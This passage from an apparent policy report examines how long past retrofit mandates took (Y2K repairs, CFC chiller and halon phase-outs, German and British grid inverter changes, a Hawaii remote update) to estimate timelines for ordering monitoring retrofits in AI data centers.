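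Even an honest report could be misleading, because agencies decided for themselves which systems were critical. The 99.9 percent figure excludes less important systems, and some organizations postponed those repairs until after the date change. In many other countries, the repair was to set the computer's clock back, which kept the machine running but left the fault in place. An order to retrofit AI data centers would need to list all the equipment it covers and define a finished change. Otherwise, owners could reach 99 percent by choosing easier definitions.

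### Whether the spending was necessary

Estimates of the worldwide cost run from about $300 billion to $500 billion. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, and the federal government's share was over $8 billion. January 1, 2000 passed with only minor failures, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

The critics' best evidence is that countries spent very different amounts but got similar results. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared countries' spending in 1999 per telephone line, using the number of lines as a rough measure of how many automated systems a country had. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Umpleby (2001) asked why countries that seemed less prepared, such as Italy, had no problems. Tom Giammo, a former GAO official, argued in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that emotion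 had driven federal agencies and that proper risk management would have saved considerable time and money.

Koskinen, in USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), said the quiet night showed that the repairs had worked. Thomas argues the same in more detail. Engineers found faults that would have disabled Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles and caused ships to lose steering control. Some faults remained. A hospital computer system miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening tests for Down's syndrome.

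Thomas responds to the comparison with Italy by arguing that late starters benefited from earlier spending elsewhere. By the time they began, suppliers had corrected their products and programmers had better tools. Systems also turned out to depend on each other less than experts had feared, so individual failures didn't spread. Thomas concedes that suppliers, consultants and the press somewhat exaggerated the threat, but thinks it is wrong to call Y2K a myth.

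Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K services, and Koskinen was defending a program he had run, so neither is neutral. Still, the argument about late starters is strong. We can't infer from Italy what would have happened if no country had made the repairs, because Italian companies used software that others had already corrected. The case for the spending is strongest for financial and administrative software, where testers found thousands of real errors. It is weaker for embedded chips, where far fewer failed than people had feared. But engineers learned this only by testing the chips, so some of that cost was unavoidable.

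### What does not carry over to AI data centers

Y2K was mostly a software problem. A supplier could correct a program once and send copies to every customer. OMB pointed out that Y2K needed no long-term research, because programmers already knew how to repair a date. A monitoring device would need a technician at every rack, and it would need more research for rival governments to trust it.

Owners also had little to gain by cheating, because a company that faked its repairs would still have had a faulty computer on January 1. An AI company could gain by evading a monitoring order, since it would keep its privacy and perhaps some computing power that its rivals had lost. Inspectors of AI data centers would therefore have to look for deliberate concealment, while the Medicare contractor was looking mainly for mistakes.

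Finally, nobody could move the Year 2000 deadline. The UK government wrote that its program "could not - and did not - come in late". Deadlines that people could move were less effective. US federal agencies missed the Office of Management and Budget's March 1999 deadline for 8 percent of their critical systems, and over a million shops were still using faulty card machines a year after Visa's first deadline. The deadline in a crisis order would also be weaker, because the government could extend it and owners who were running late would ask for more time.

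## The ozone phase-out: banning production did not replace the equipment

The Year 2000 deadline applied to equipment already in use. The international program to protect the ozone layer, which began a decade earlier, mostly set deadlines for factories to stop making certain chemicals and let the owners of existing equipment decide when to change it. The factories stopped on schedule, but much of the equipment ran for many more years.

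### What the Montreal Protocol controlled

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were standard coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners. Halons, a related group of gases, put out fires without damaging electronics. Both destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit both in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, then tightened the schedule for developed countries twice.

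| Agreed in | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | cut by half from mid-1998 | no increase from 1992 |
| 1990 | end by 2000 | end by 2000 |
| 1992 | end by January 1, 1996 | end by January 1, 1994 |

Developing countries had until 2010. A Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed on in 1990 and richer countries pay for, helps them with the cost.

The treaty limits each country's production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Gas already inside a machine doesn't count, and neither does gas recovered from one machine and reused in another. A country could therefore report zero consumption while all its old equipment was still running.

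Production ended quickly because only a few chemical companies made these gases. Halon producers had about 13 months between the November 1992 decision and the ban. White and Zamparutti (2007) report in *Review of the implementation of Regulation (EC) No 2037/2000* that the European Community's production of ozone-depleting substances eventually fell by 99.5 percent, weighted by the damage each one does. But they still found large amounts of these substances in place, especially in the insulating foam of buildings.

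### American building chillers

The best record of what happened to installed equipment covers chillers, the large machines that cool water for air conditioning in offices, hospitals and airports. Owners could convert a CFC chiller to another refrigerant or replace it, but no general American rule required them to do either. The Air-Conditioning and Refrigeration Institute (ARI), the manufacturers' association, surveyed its members every year to count the conversions and replacements.

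In the table, "changed" means converted or replaced. The counts for 1996, 1998, 2001 and 2002 and the yearly totals for 1997 and 2000 come from adding or subtracting ARI's other figures.

| January 1 | CFC chillers left | Changed during the year | Share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 (production ban) | 65,400 | 4,356 | 7% |
| 1997 | 61,019 | 4,728 | 8% |
| 1998 | 56,291 | 4,231 | 8% |
| 1999 | 52,060 | 3,576 | 7% |
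| 2000 | 48,484 | 4,148 | 9% |
| 2001 | 44,336 | 2,931 | 7% |
| 2002 | 41,405 | 2,594 | 6% |
| 2003 | 38,811 | 2,585 | 7% |
| 2004 | 36,226 | 2,753 | 8% |
| 2005 | 33,300 | | |

The last count comes from ACHR News' *Replacement, Conversion Of CFC Chillers Slower Than Expected* (2005). *Non-CFC chillers*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration, gives 37,300 instead. That is probably a misprint, because the summary also reports that owners had changed 46,703 of the original 80,000 chillers, which leaves about 33,300.

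From the start of 1997 to the start of 2005, owners changed about 3,500 chillers a year on average. The yearly number fell, but it stayed between 6 and 9 percent of the chillers still left. When the percentage is steady and the total is shrinking, fewer chillers are changed each year, so the last ones take a long time to change.

Calculating t50 requires a starting number of chillers and a starting date, and the sources disagree about both. *CFC chiller phaseout slower than expected* (Dooley, 1997) dates the figure of 80,000 to 1992. The *Report of the TEAP Chiller Task Force* (2004), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), dates it to 1993, and ACHR News dates it to the end of 1995. The last date can't be right, because owners would then have had to change 19,000 chillers in 1996 alone, and Appliance Manufacturer's *CFC chiller phaseout crawls along* (1997) puts the number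 changed at 4,356, apparently for that year. *Containing CFC refrigerants; The conversion to new refrigerants*, a paper from the manufacturer Trane, counts more than 80,000 chillers in the United States and Canada together.

The total was also partly a guess. American shipments from 1980 through 1993 add up to about 41,000 chillers, and ARI's estimate includes another 39,000 older ones.

Half of the 65,400 chillers still running when the production ban took effect were gone by about March 2005, so t50 for those was a little over nine years. Owners had changed half of the full base of 80,000 by around July 2002, six and a half years after the ban, but that half includes some 14,600 chillers changed before the ban took effect.

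t90 was much further off. If owners had gone on changing 7.3 percent of the remaining chillers every year, the average for 1997 to 2004, they would have got down to 8,000 in late 2023. In fact they seem to have slowed down. ACEEE's *CFC Chiller Position Paper* (2010), from an energy-efficiency group, says that some 30,000 remained in January 2010. It also says that owners had replaced two-thirds of them, which would leave about 27,000.

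Chillers normally last 25 to 30 years. If the 80,000 had been evenly spread in age, about 2,700 to 3,200 would have worn out each year. Owners changed more than that in the late 1990s, but from 2001 to 2004 they changed only 2,600 to 2,900 a year. By then the ban was doing little or nothing to speed up replacement.

### Why owners kept them

The simplest explanation is that they could still get refrigerant. Before the ban, many people in the industry expected a shortage. In February 1994, Hubbard warned in *Converting Chillers to CFC-Free Refrigerants* that the country could be 1 to 3 million pounds short of CFC-11, the most common type, by 1996, and that the price could rise to well over $20 a pound. Hubbard managed chiller conversions for the manufacturer York and so had a commercial interest in the warning. But Dooley (1997), in *Industry status of CFC chiller retrofits and replacements*,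 also thought that demand for servicing could exceed the amount recovered from old machines until late 1999.

Stockpiled refrigerant at first replaced what the chillers leaked, and later the refrigerant in retired chillers could replace nearly all of it. UNEP's figures for 36,800 American chillers imply that each held about 390 kilograms of refrigerant and leaked 7.5 percent of it a year, or 1,082 tonnes in total. The 2,585 chillers that owners retired in 2003 would have held about 1,010 tonnes. If technicians recovered all of it, they could replace 94 percent of what the others leaked. Each retired chiller would then supply enough refrigerant to replace a year's leakage from about 13 others.

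Refrigerant was also a minor expense. At $20 a pound, replacing a year's leakage would have cost about $1,300 per chiller. A new chiller cost around $193,000, based on ACEEE's 2010 figures of $470 per ton of cooling and an average size of 411 tons.

If governments banned new AI chips, owners of existing chips could similarly use parts from retired servers to repair the rest.

Manufacturers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued that owners were passing up an easy saving. The EPA said that a new chiller typically paid for itself within five years in places that need cooling for more than three months a year, according to ACHR News' *CFC Chiller Phaseout Slows*. ARI's own figures suggest a longer wait. It estimated in ACHR News (2000) that changing 35,304 chillers would save owners $480 million a year in electricity, or about $13,600 per chiller. At that rate, a $193,000 chiller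 would pay for itself in 14 years. The actual payback time was probably shorter, because the $193,000 price dates from ten years after the savings estimate and new chillers also needed less maintenance. Even so, many owners may have had good financial reasons to wait.

The industry's favorite explanation for the delay was tax law. Engineered Systems' *New Legislation Would Spur Replacement of CFC Chillers* describes how owners had to depreciate a chiller over 39 years, so they could deduct only a small part of its cost from their taxable income each year. For a $193,000 chiller, that is about $5,000 a year. Dooley (1999), in *Survey estimates continued use of CFC chillers; nearly two-thirds still in service*, reported a proposal to shorten the period to four years, and members of Congress were still promoting a bill in 2004. The rule must have discouraged some companies, but it can't explain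 the whole delay, because by 2010 up to half of the remaining chillers were in buildings whose owners paid no tax, such as public bodies. ACEEE blamed the high initial cost, which affects owners whether or not they pay tax.

The economy mattered too. Engineered Systems' *Economy Affects CFC Chiller Phaseout* (2003) attributes part of the slowdown in 2002 to weak growth.

The slow replacement of chillers is better explained by weak demand than by limited factory capacity, although capacity would have mattered a great deal if owners had been in a hurry. Hubbard put the industry's capacity at 4,000 to 5,000 units a year. ARI's members shipped 5,955 large chillers in 1993 and 9,444 in 1995, a rise of 59 percent in two years. By 2003 they were shipping only 5,742. If they could still have made as many as in 1995, they could have shipped another 3,700 a year, more than enough to double the pace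 of American replacements.

An order to replace all 80,000 chillers would have taken the factories eight and a half years to fill at the 1995 rate, even with no exports and no chillers for new buildings. Skilled technicians would also have been in short supply. Hubbard considered 9,000 conversions a year a fast pace for all the country's qualified technicians. At that pace, converting the CFC-11 chillers alone, about 85 percent of the total, would have taken seven and a half years.

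### Few owners chose a retrofit

Converting a chiller was the closest equivalent to retrofitting an AI rack. For a CFC-11 machine with an external motor, a technician opened the compressor, replaced the seals and gaskets that the new refrigerant would dissolve, and adjusted the controls. This cost 20 to 30 percent of the price of a new chiller, but the machine lost 10 to 15 percent of its efficiency and capacity. Recovering the loss required new gears, which raised the cost to 40 to 60 percent of the price of a new chiller. If the motor was sealed inside, the conversion also required rewinding or replacing it, and even the basic version cost at least half as much as a new machine.

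Hubbard thought conversion was a realistic choice at least 80 percent of the time, but of the 41,189 chillers that owners had converted or replaced by the start of 2003, they had converted 8,697, or 21 percent. In 2003 they converted only 187 of 2,585. UNEP explains that most of the suitable machines had already been converted and the others were getting old.

A planner who assumes that owners will retrofit because it's cheaper may therefore order too many retrofit kits and too few new machines. For AI chips, this risk is greatest when a much better generation is about to arrive, because few owners will want to pay to retrofit hardware they expect to scrap.

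### What forecasters expected

The industry published forecasts throughout the 1990s. The first in the table is from *Slow conversion to non-CFCs worries chiller manufacturers* (Mahoney, 1993), and the second is from *Chiller survey says* (ACHR News, 1995).

| Forecast made in | CFC chillers expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | 67,000 at the start of 1996 | 65,400 |
| April 1995 | about 45,000 at the start of 1998 | 56,291 |
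| April 1997 | 42,400 at the start of 2000 | 48,484 |
| 1999 | none by 2010 | 27,000 to 30,000 |

The first forecast was nearly right. At the time, manufacturers were complaining that owners were slow to act and warning that they couldn't meet a last-minute surge in demand. The 1995 forecast was much further off, implying that owners would change at least 9,000 chillers a year once production ended, about twice as many as they did. ARI presumably expected the ban to cause a rush. The 1997 forecast was based on about 6,200 changes a year, but owners made about 4,200.

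The 1999 forecast in ACHR News was wrong for another reason. It projected that the latest yearly total, 4,231, would continue until no chillers were left, but the owners most willing to replace their chillers had presumably done so first. A monthly installation rate from the middle of an AI retrofit would be just as misleading about how long the last 10 percent would take.

Even one-year forecasts were often too high. ARI's members expected to change 3,124 chillers in 2002 and 3,241 in 2004, but the actual totals were 17 and 15 percent lower.

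In May 1994, the US Navy's engineering command ordered its shore bases to replace or convert all cooling equipment that used CFCs by the end of 2000, according to *Centrifugal chillers*. Even though the Navy could order its own bases to make the change, it gave them more than six and a half years.

Developing countries moved more slowly. UNEP estimated in 2004 that they had 15,000 to 20,000 CFC chillers, which owners generally ran until they failed catastrophically. Programs in Côte d'Ivoire, Thailand, Mexico and Turkey helped replace some, but outside Côte d'Ivoire they could cover only part of the total.

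### Halon: an order to remove installed systems

Halon, a fire-extinguishing gas, is more directly comparable to a crisis order because the European Union eventually required owners to remove it. Many of those owners ran computer rooms. About 75 percent of the halon 1301 used in North America protected computers, telephone switches and similar electronics, according to *Status of Industry Efforts to Replace Halon Fire Extinguishing Agents* (Wickham 2002). A fixed system detects a fire and fills the room with gas, which leaves no residue. The US military helped develop these systems after several serious fires, including one in a Pentagon computer room that burned for five hours. A second type, halon 1211, was common in portable extinguishers.

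The United States banned production from January 1994 but let owners keep their systems. Wickham estimates that North America had about 110,000 systems in 1992 and 76,000 at the end of 2000, a fall of 31 percent in eight years. Wickham got these rough figures by dividing a modeled quantity of gas by an average of 200 kilograms per system.

Wickham, whose study the EPA sponsored, found that replacing a working system was "a rare event" outside the US Army. Recycled halon was so cheap that refilling a system after a fire cost less than installing a different kind. The alternatives the industry developed were all more expensive and less effective than halon, though it had expected the opposite. Each new gas also needed EPA acceptance, inclusion in a technical standard, and laboratory approval of both the gas and a complete system. Eight years after production ended, Wickham considered only four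 of 13 candidates commercially viable in the United States.

The EU took a stricter approach in June 2000 with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2037/2000* (2000). *Highlights of the New EC Regulation* sets out the dates:

- October 1, 2000: the regulation applies.
- December 31, 2002: the last day for refilling a system with recycled halon.
- December 31, 2003: owners must have removed all halon systems and extinguishers, except for critical uses.

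Owners had 42 months from the law's adoption. The ban on refilling put pressure on them a year before the deadline, because a system that discharged its gas in 2003 became useless. The regulation also banned refilling CFC chillers, so a European chiller that needed work on its cooling circuit had to be removed. UNEP's figures probably can't show whether this made Europe faster than America. UNEP lists 4,600 of Europe's 10,000 CFC chillers as remaining, but that is exactly the American proportion, 46 percent, so it probably applied the American rate to Europe instead of counting.

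The critical uses included aircraft, warships, some oil and gas facilities, the Channel Tunnel, and command centers essential to national security. Ordinary commercial computer rooms were not on the list.

There appears to be no EU-wide count of how many systems owners removed on time, and the evidence from individual countries is patchy. In Britain, ministers told Parliament of an industry representative's estimate that 7.5 to 8 million portable extinguishers were in circulation in the mid-1990s and perhaps 2.5 million remained in 2001 (Hansard, 2003). On those figures, about two-thirds had gone before the removal deadline was near, which left an average of more than 800,000 a year to collect by the end of 2003.

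In March 2003, ten months before the deadline, the government was still considering an industry proposal to help with the collection. Lord Beaumont complained that the extinguishers were expensive to dispose of legally but very cheap to dispose of illegally (Hansard's *Halon Fire Extinguishers*). The minister, Lord Whitty, relied on the annual fire checks that most businesses have for insurance. When another member asked how many extinguishers belonged to people who had no such checks, Whitty could give only the total. An order covering small clusters of AI chips would face the same difficulty with owners whom no inspector regularly visits.

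In *Gap Analysis for the Implementation of EC Regulation 2037/2000*, Marnane (2005) found that more than a year after the deadline, the Irish government hadn't formally made anyone responsible for enforcing the rules on recovering halon or sent the European Commission the required reports. The research suggested that few halon systems were still in use, and Marnane attributed compliance in general to the lack of supplies. Removal can apparently get quite far without much enforcement if owners can't refill their equipment. But Ireland had never used much of these chemicals, and nobody had kept records that would show when the systems were removed.

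The same regulation required the removal of CFCs from scrapped refrigerators by the start of 2002. Only Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were ready, according to the Institute for European Environmental Policy (IEEP, 2023). The regulation was ambiguous about whether the rule covered the insulating foam as well as the cooling circuit. Britain blamed the Commission for taking until July 2001 to confirm that it did, when most of the time to prepare had passed.

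Halon's exemptions had a similar problem. A later review found that member states disagreed about which uses were critical, so the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 744/2010* (2010) listed each use separately and gave it an end date, ranging from 2013 to 2040. The 2040 date, 37 years after the original deadline, applies to several systems on military ships and aircraft for which nobody had found a substitute. Britain kept that date for its submarines, according to *Critical uses of halons*. Britain's deadline for the portable extinguishers in aircraft cabins was December 31, 2025 (UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Decommissioning of Halon 1211 and Halon 2402 in Handheld Fire Extinguishers*).

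Removing halon systems in Europe also made it easier to keep them in America. Wickham reports that after the regulation took effect, the American price of recycled halon 1301 fell from over $10 a pound to a little over $4, as some of the gas from European systems was shipped to America. The EU had intended some exports. In June 2003, the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2003) supported letting owners store recovered halon or export it for critical uses. If one group of countries ordered its companies to remove their AI chips, many cheap used chips could likewise reach countries that hadn't joined, unless the order required owners to destroy the chips.

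Even the size of the world's halon stock was uncertain. In its 2006 assessment, UNEP's *Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* estimated that 50,000 tonnes of halon 1301 remained at the end of 2005. By then, factories in developed countries had produced no new halon for more than a decade, yet the estimate was higher than the 39,000 tonnes given in the 2002 assessment.

### Smuggling and secret production

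Ending legal production made the remaining gas valuable. A US tax on new CFCs, which reached $5.35 a pound in 1995, raised the price further. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally, so smugglers bought them cheaply abroad and brought them in labeled as recycled gas or as cargo bound for another country. Much of the smuggled gas went into car air conditioners. Mid-1990s estimates put the worldwide illegal trade at around 20,000 tonnes a year, though nobody could measure it directly.

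American customs, tax and environmental agencies worked together to find the smugglers, partly by comparing shipping papers with import permits. By 1999 they had seized millions of pounds of CFCs and brought dozens of prosecutions, according to Dooley. A million pounds is about 450 tonnes, so the seizures were probably a small part of the trade.

The largest known violation came later and involved new production. By 2010 all countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for ordinary uses, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old chillers and foam still leaked it, but the total in the atmosphere should have fallen faster and faster. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, and concluded that someone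 was probably making CFC-11 again.

A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They couldn't locate the rest because large parts of the world are too far from a monitoring station. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The treaty's members asked for an expert review, which was published as UNEP's *Decision XXX/3 TEAP Task Force Report on Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2019).

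China inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to roughly their 2008–2012 level, and measurements showed a large drop in eastern China. The violation had lasted more than five years before anyone reported it publicly, but emissions fell quickly after that.

Old equipment made new CFC-11 production harder to detect. Chillers and foam were still legally leaking the gas, so scientists had to estimate those leaks before they could say that any of the emissions came from new production. They needed only a few monitoring stations because the atmosphere mixes emissions from every country. AI chips release no comparable gas, so inspectors would have to look for undeclared chips country by country.

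## Power grid retrofits: German solar inverters and comparable orders

The ozone rules worked mainly by cutting off supplies and waiting. In 2012, Germany instead ordered changes to several hundred thousand solar power systems that were already running, with deadlines that depended on system size. Most needed only new settings, but someone usually had to change them on site, and the work ran years past the deadlines.

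### The 50.2 hertz fault

The European grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second). The frequency rises when power plants produce more than customers use, and falls when they produce less. German rules used to require generators on local networks to disconnect immediately at 50.2 hertz, which did little harm while solar power was rare. But by 2011, about 9 gigawatts of solar capacity could have switched off at the same time on a sunny day, according to the German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services*. The whole European grid's reserves could replace only 3 gigawatts, so a brief surplus could have caused a blackout.

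In October 2011, grid operators and the solar industry jointly presented *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem*. They proposed changing about 315,000 systems of more than 10 kilowatts and leaving out small rooftop systems on single-family homes. Most systems would need a site visit, because remote maintenance was often possible only for those well above 100 kilowatts. They expected the work to take about three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, and to cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system.

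By then the problem had largely stopped growing. According to the engineering association VDE, grid operators and manufacturers began voluntarily applying a new rule to new inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid, in May 2011. Under the rule, an inverter gradually reduces its output as the grid's frequency rises from 50.2 to 51.5 hertz.

### An order that needed almost no new parts

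The government's order, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), took effect on July 26, 2012, nine months after the study. It put the largest systems first because retrofitting them made the most power safe per visit.

| Size of system | Deadline | Months after the order |
|---|---|---|
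| Over 100 kilowatts | August 31, 2013 | 13 |
| Over 30 kilowatts | May 31, 2014 | 22 |
| Over 10 kilowatts | December 31, 2014 | 29 |

For systems on low-voltage networks, the order gave technicians a series of fallbacks:

1. Update the inverter to the full new standard.
2. If that would mean replacing the inverter, set it to an older curve for reducing output.
3. If that isn't possible either, give it a new fixed switch-off frequency between 50.25 and 51 hertz. Grid operators spread these values evenly, so that systems would drop off in small groups.
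4. If even this would mean replacing the inverter, leave it alone.

The study had projected that about two-thirds of the conversions would use a fixed frequency. The fallbacks kept factories from holding up the work, but the result was less predictable than under the full standard. Döring, Beier and colleagues were still unsure how the scattered switch-off values would affect a large disturbance when they wrote *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (2018), a report for the ministry.

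### Eight weeks' notice for a short job

The order made local grid operators responsible for retrofitting systems that belonged to other people. The operators of the long-distance grid had eight weeks to give them a list of which fallback suited each inverter model. The long-distance operators completed the list on January 21, 2013, about four months late, according to their page *System Stability Regulation*.

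A local operator that needed details of the inverter had to write to the owner and allow at least four weeks for an answer. It then had to propose an appointment at least four weeks ahead, which the owner could postpone by up to three weeks. These waits alone could take 8 to 11 weeks. The guide to the list, *Wechselrichter-Liste für Verteilnetzbetreiber* (2014), gives times for the job itself in minutes per inverter.

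An electrician on the operator's register could do many of the conversions, using tools such as a laptop and a USB cable. Some manufacturers required special training. Others let only their own technicians do the conversions, and the guide recorded whether those technicians could work on site or had to take the inverter back to the factory.

Identifying an inverter could be harder than changing it. Two inverters of the same model might need different treatment depending on their serial number, software version or year of manufacture. Some SMA and Schüco inverters displayed a channel name instead of the model name, so owners reported models that didn't seem to be on the list. The grid operators added a table of these names in March 2013.

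If an inverter model wasn't on the list, nobody had to convert it, but the local operator had to report it. This was a practical way to deal with rare inverters. In an order for AI data centers, the same exemption would let an owner avoid monitoring by using hardware that the government hadn't listed.

Owners normally paid nothing, according to the utilities' association BDEW (2012). Grid fees covered half the cost, and the surcharge that electricity customers paid for renewable power covered the other half. The inverter maker Fronius warned in *Umrüstprozess zur 50,2 Hz Verordnung* (2012) that owners who didn't cooperate risked losing their subsidies for the power they sold. By the fall of 2013 the program had cost about €12.7 million for 14,330 systems. That is nearly €900 per system, well above the study's range, but these early systems had 13 or 14 inverters each on average, so the cost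 per inverter was about €66.

### Slow at first, then faster than planned

Local operators had reported only those 14,330 systems by September 30, 2013, 14 months after the order. At that rate, converting all of the roughly 400,000 affected systems would have taken 33 years. But about half were finished by August 2014, according to pv magazine. Installers had therefore converted about 17,000 a month since the previous September, well above the study's forecast. The first year's figures were a poor basis for planning because much of that year went into preparing lists and letters.

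At 17,000 conversions a month, installers were too slow to finish by the end of 2014. They would have had to convert more than 40,000 systems a month. The roughly 90,000 systems between 30 and 100 kilowatts had missed their May deadline, which Germany's Renewable Energies Agency blamed on the number of parties involved.

The reported total also kept rising, from 315,000 systems in the 2011 study to 400,000 in pv magazine and about 500,000 in Döring and colleagues. Part of the increase may come from the order's wider scope, which included some older systems and some on medium-voltage networks. If 500,000 is right, the 200,000 conversions reported in August 2014 were 40 percent of the total, and t50 was about 28 months instead of 25.

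Döring and colleagues reported that the solar work was complete by the end of 2018. They said each of Germany's two retrofit programs took six years or more, which apparently includes planning. Even if those six years began with the 2011 study, the solar program ended about three years after its last deadline.

pv Europe's *Fact check*, a trade report from 2025, says that all systems above 10 kilowatts from before 2012 had been retrofitted. That can't be literally true, since the order exempted inverters that would have needed replacing. Döring and colleagues estimated that low-voltage systems still feeding in power at risky settings could produce between 2.65 and 3.35 gigawatts at once. The range is wide because nobody had reliable information on some systems' settings. The European grid operators' limit for Germany was 3.16 gigawatts, so six years after the order it was still uncertain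 whether Germany had met it.

### The 49.5 hertz order

Germany had the opposite problem at wind farms and at biomass, hydroelectric and combined heat and power plants. BMWi reports that plants with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would have shut down if the frequency had fallen to 49.5 hertz, just when the grid needed more power. Studies in 2011 had pointed to a danger at low frequencies, but the cabinet didn't approve an order for these plants until December 17, 2014, when the solar retrofit was well under way. BMWi expected the order to cover about 21,000 plants. Döring and colleagues later put the number at about 19,600.

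This time the owners had to arrange the work. The steps, as set out in the order and in BDEW's *Fristen gemäß Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2015), began in March 2015:

1. Local operators had four weeks to report certain private networks to the long-distance grid operators.
2. The long-distance operators had another four weeks to send out the new settings.
3. Local operators had ten weeks to write to the plant owners.
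4. Owners had six weeks to confirm that they had received the letter, and 12 months from receiving it to prove that they had made the change.

This adds up to about 16 months. Owners could get six more months if, for example, they had a maintenance visit coming up or were applying for an exemption. Grid operators had up to nine months to decide on an exemption, and the owner's deadline was paused until they decided. A plant could therefore still be within the rules after 31 months.

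Owners paid the first €7.50 of retrofit costs per kilowatt of capacity and a quarter of any cost above that. The owner of a two-megawatt wind turbine, for example, paid the first €15,000. Grid operators had to check a sample of the plants, and owners who missed the deadline or refused access could be fined.

By the end of 2018, about 45 months after the order, owners and grid operators had finished work on 46.9 of the 47.6 gigawatts covered, or 98.5 percent. About 140 megawatts of that remained risky because a full change wasn't possible. Döring and colleagues expected the remaining 0.7 gigawatts to be finished in 2019.

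The order covered more than three times as much capacity as the solar retrofit but only about one twenty-fifth as many plants. It still took around four years, so having fewer sites didn't shorten the program in proportion. Exemption requests, maintenance schedules and missing documents could delay a single plant as much as they could delay a whole district of solar roofs.

By 2018 only Germany and Italy had carried out retrofits. Grid operators in France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for the old inverters to wear out, which takes 10 to 20 years. All these countries share one grid. Döring and colleagues simulated it, based mainly on equipment in place at the end of 2017, and found 341 hours a year in which losing a 3-gigawatt power plant would have forced automatic blackouts in parts of the grid. Retrofitting another 3 gigawatts of the most sensitive plants, all outside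 Germany, would have removed this danger. Extra reserve power could also have removed it, without waiting for a retrofit.

### Britain: paying owners to come forward

Small generators in Britain have "loss-of-mains" protection, which switches them off if their part of the network is cut off from the rest, so that they don't keep powering lines that repair crews believe are dead. But older settings were so sensitive that an ordinary disturbance could trigger the protection, and some generators disconnected this way during a power cut on August 9, 2019.

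The rules required most generators of up to 50 megawatts installed before February 2018 to have new settings by September 1, 2022. The Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme (ALoMCP) paid owners to act sooner. It offered £1,500 for the first device that needed new settings, £500 for each further one up to a limit, and £4,000 for each relay that needed replacing, according to ALoMCP's *Are your generators compliant?* (2022). Payments fell to 80 percent and then 70 percent for owners who finished late, and owners who did nothing risked disconnection.

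ALoMCP's *Window 5 Report* shows how far the program had got by January 14, 2021, about 13 months after the first conversions.

| Stage | Sites | Capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Application approved | 5,594 | 10,700 |
| Owner reports the work complete | 4,017 | 7,410 |
| Grid company has checked the evidence | 3,188 | 5,535 |

Owners had reported completing 27 percent of the program's 27-gigawatt goal, and grid companies had confirmed about 20 percent of the goal. Grid companies had by then written to more than 11,000 sites. Some 800 sites of 5 to 50 megawatts made up 84 percent of the capacity still unaccounted for. Their owners had neither applied nor said that they already complied. Applications covered about 43 percent of the capacity in this size range, compared with over 70 percent for sites of 1 to 5 megawatts. The rate may have been lower for larger sites because £1,500 mattered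 little to their owners.

A £5,000 bonus for finishing within four weeks worked well for the owners who took it, with 45 of the 49 approved sites reporting that they had finished. But a bonus can't speed up owners who never reply, and those 49 sites were a tiny part of the total.

During the retrofit, the program also had to revise its estimate of how much capacity had one sensitive type of protection. The initial estimate was 2 to 10 gigawatts. By January 2021, applications and replies had narrowed the range to between 3.5 and 7.9 gigawatts.

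In March 2023, six months after the deadline, the grid operator NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* said that the capacity at risk of disconnecting had fallen by an average of 58 percent. This suggests that a good deal of sensitive equipment remained, though the figure isn't the share of owners who complied. On its page *Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme*, published after funding closed, the grid company SP Energy Networks still asks owners to declare whether they comply.

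A similar program in Ireland came closer to completion. EirGrid (2023), the Irish grid operator, reports that after "many years" the program had covered some 800 sites and only 19 megawatts of older generation remained unchanged. In Northern Ireland, generator owners had to pay for the work themselves, so the grid operator had little control over when they did it.

### Hawaii: 800,000 devices in a day

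The utility Hawaiian Electric and the manufacturer Enphase changed the settings of about 800,000 microinverters on Oahu, Hawaii, in a single day, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu*. They did it over the internet, so nobody had to visit the sites. The new settings helped solar systems stay connected during disturbances. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *HECO completes an upgrade for rooftop solar integration* covered the finished work on February 3, 2015.

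The 800,000 figure overstates the labor saved, since a microinverter serves a single panel and each roof has many. The microinverters together supplied up to 140 megawatts, which is 28,000 roofs if the average roof had 5 kilowatts. Twenty crews each visiting five roofs a day would have needed 280 working days, or more than a year. Enphase said the remote update saved tens of millions of dollars. At the German study's cost per system, 28,000 visits would have cost €6 million to €16 million, so the company's figure seems high unless it includes replacing some equipment.

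The one-day figure also excludes preparation. Enphase and the utility had to agree on settings that would suit the island's grid, and NREL, a US government energy laboratory, called the project "a major effort". NREL added that it would have been harder if one manufacturer hadn't dominated the market, and many other companies' inverters may have lacked a suitable communication link. Enphase's microinverters made up about 60 percent of Oahu's small-scale solar capacity, so the update passed t50 in a day but couldn't reach t90.

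### Texas: 41 days to prepare for winter

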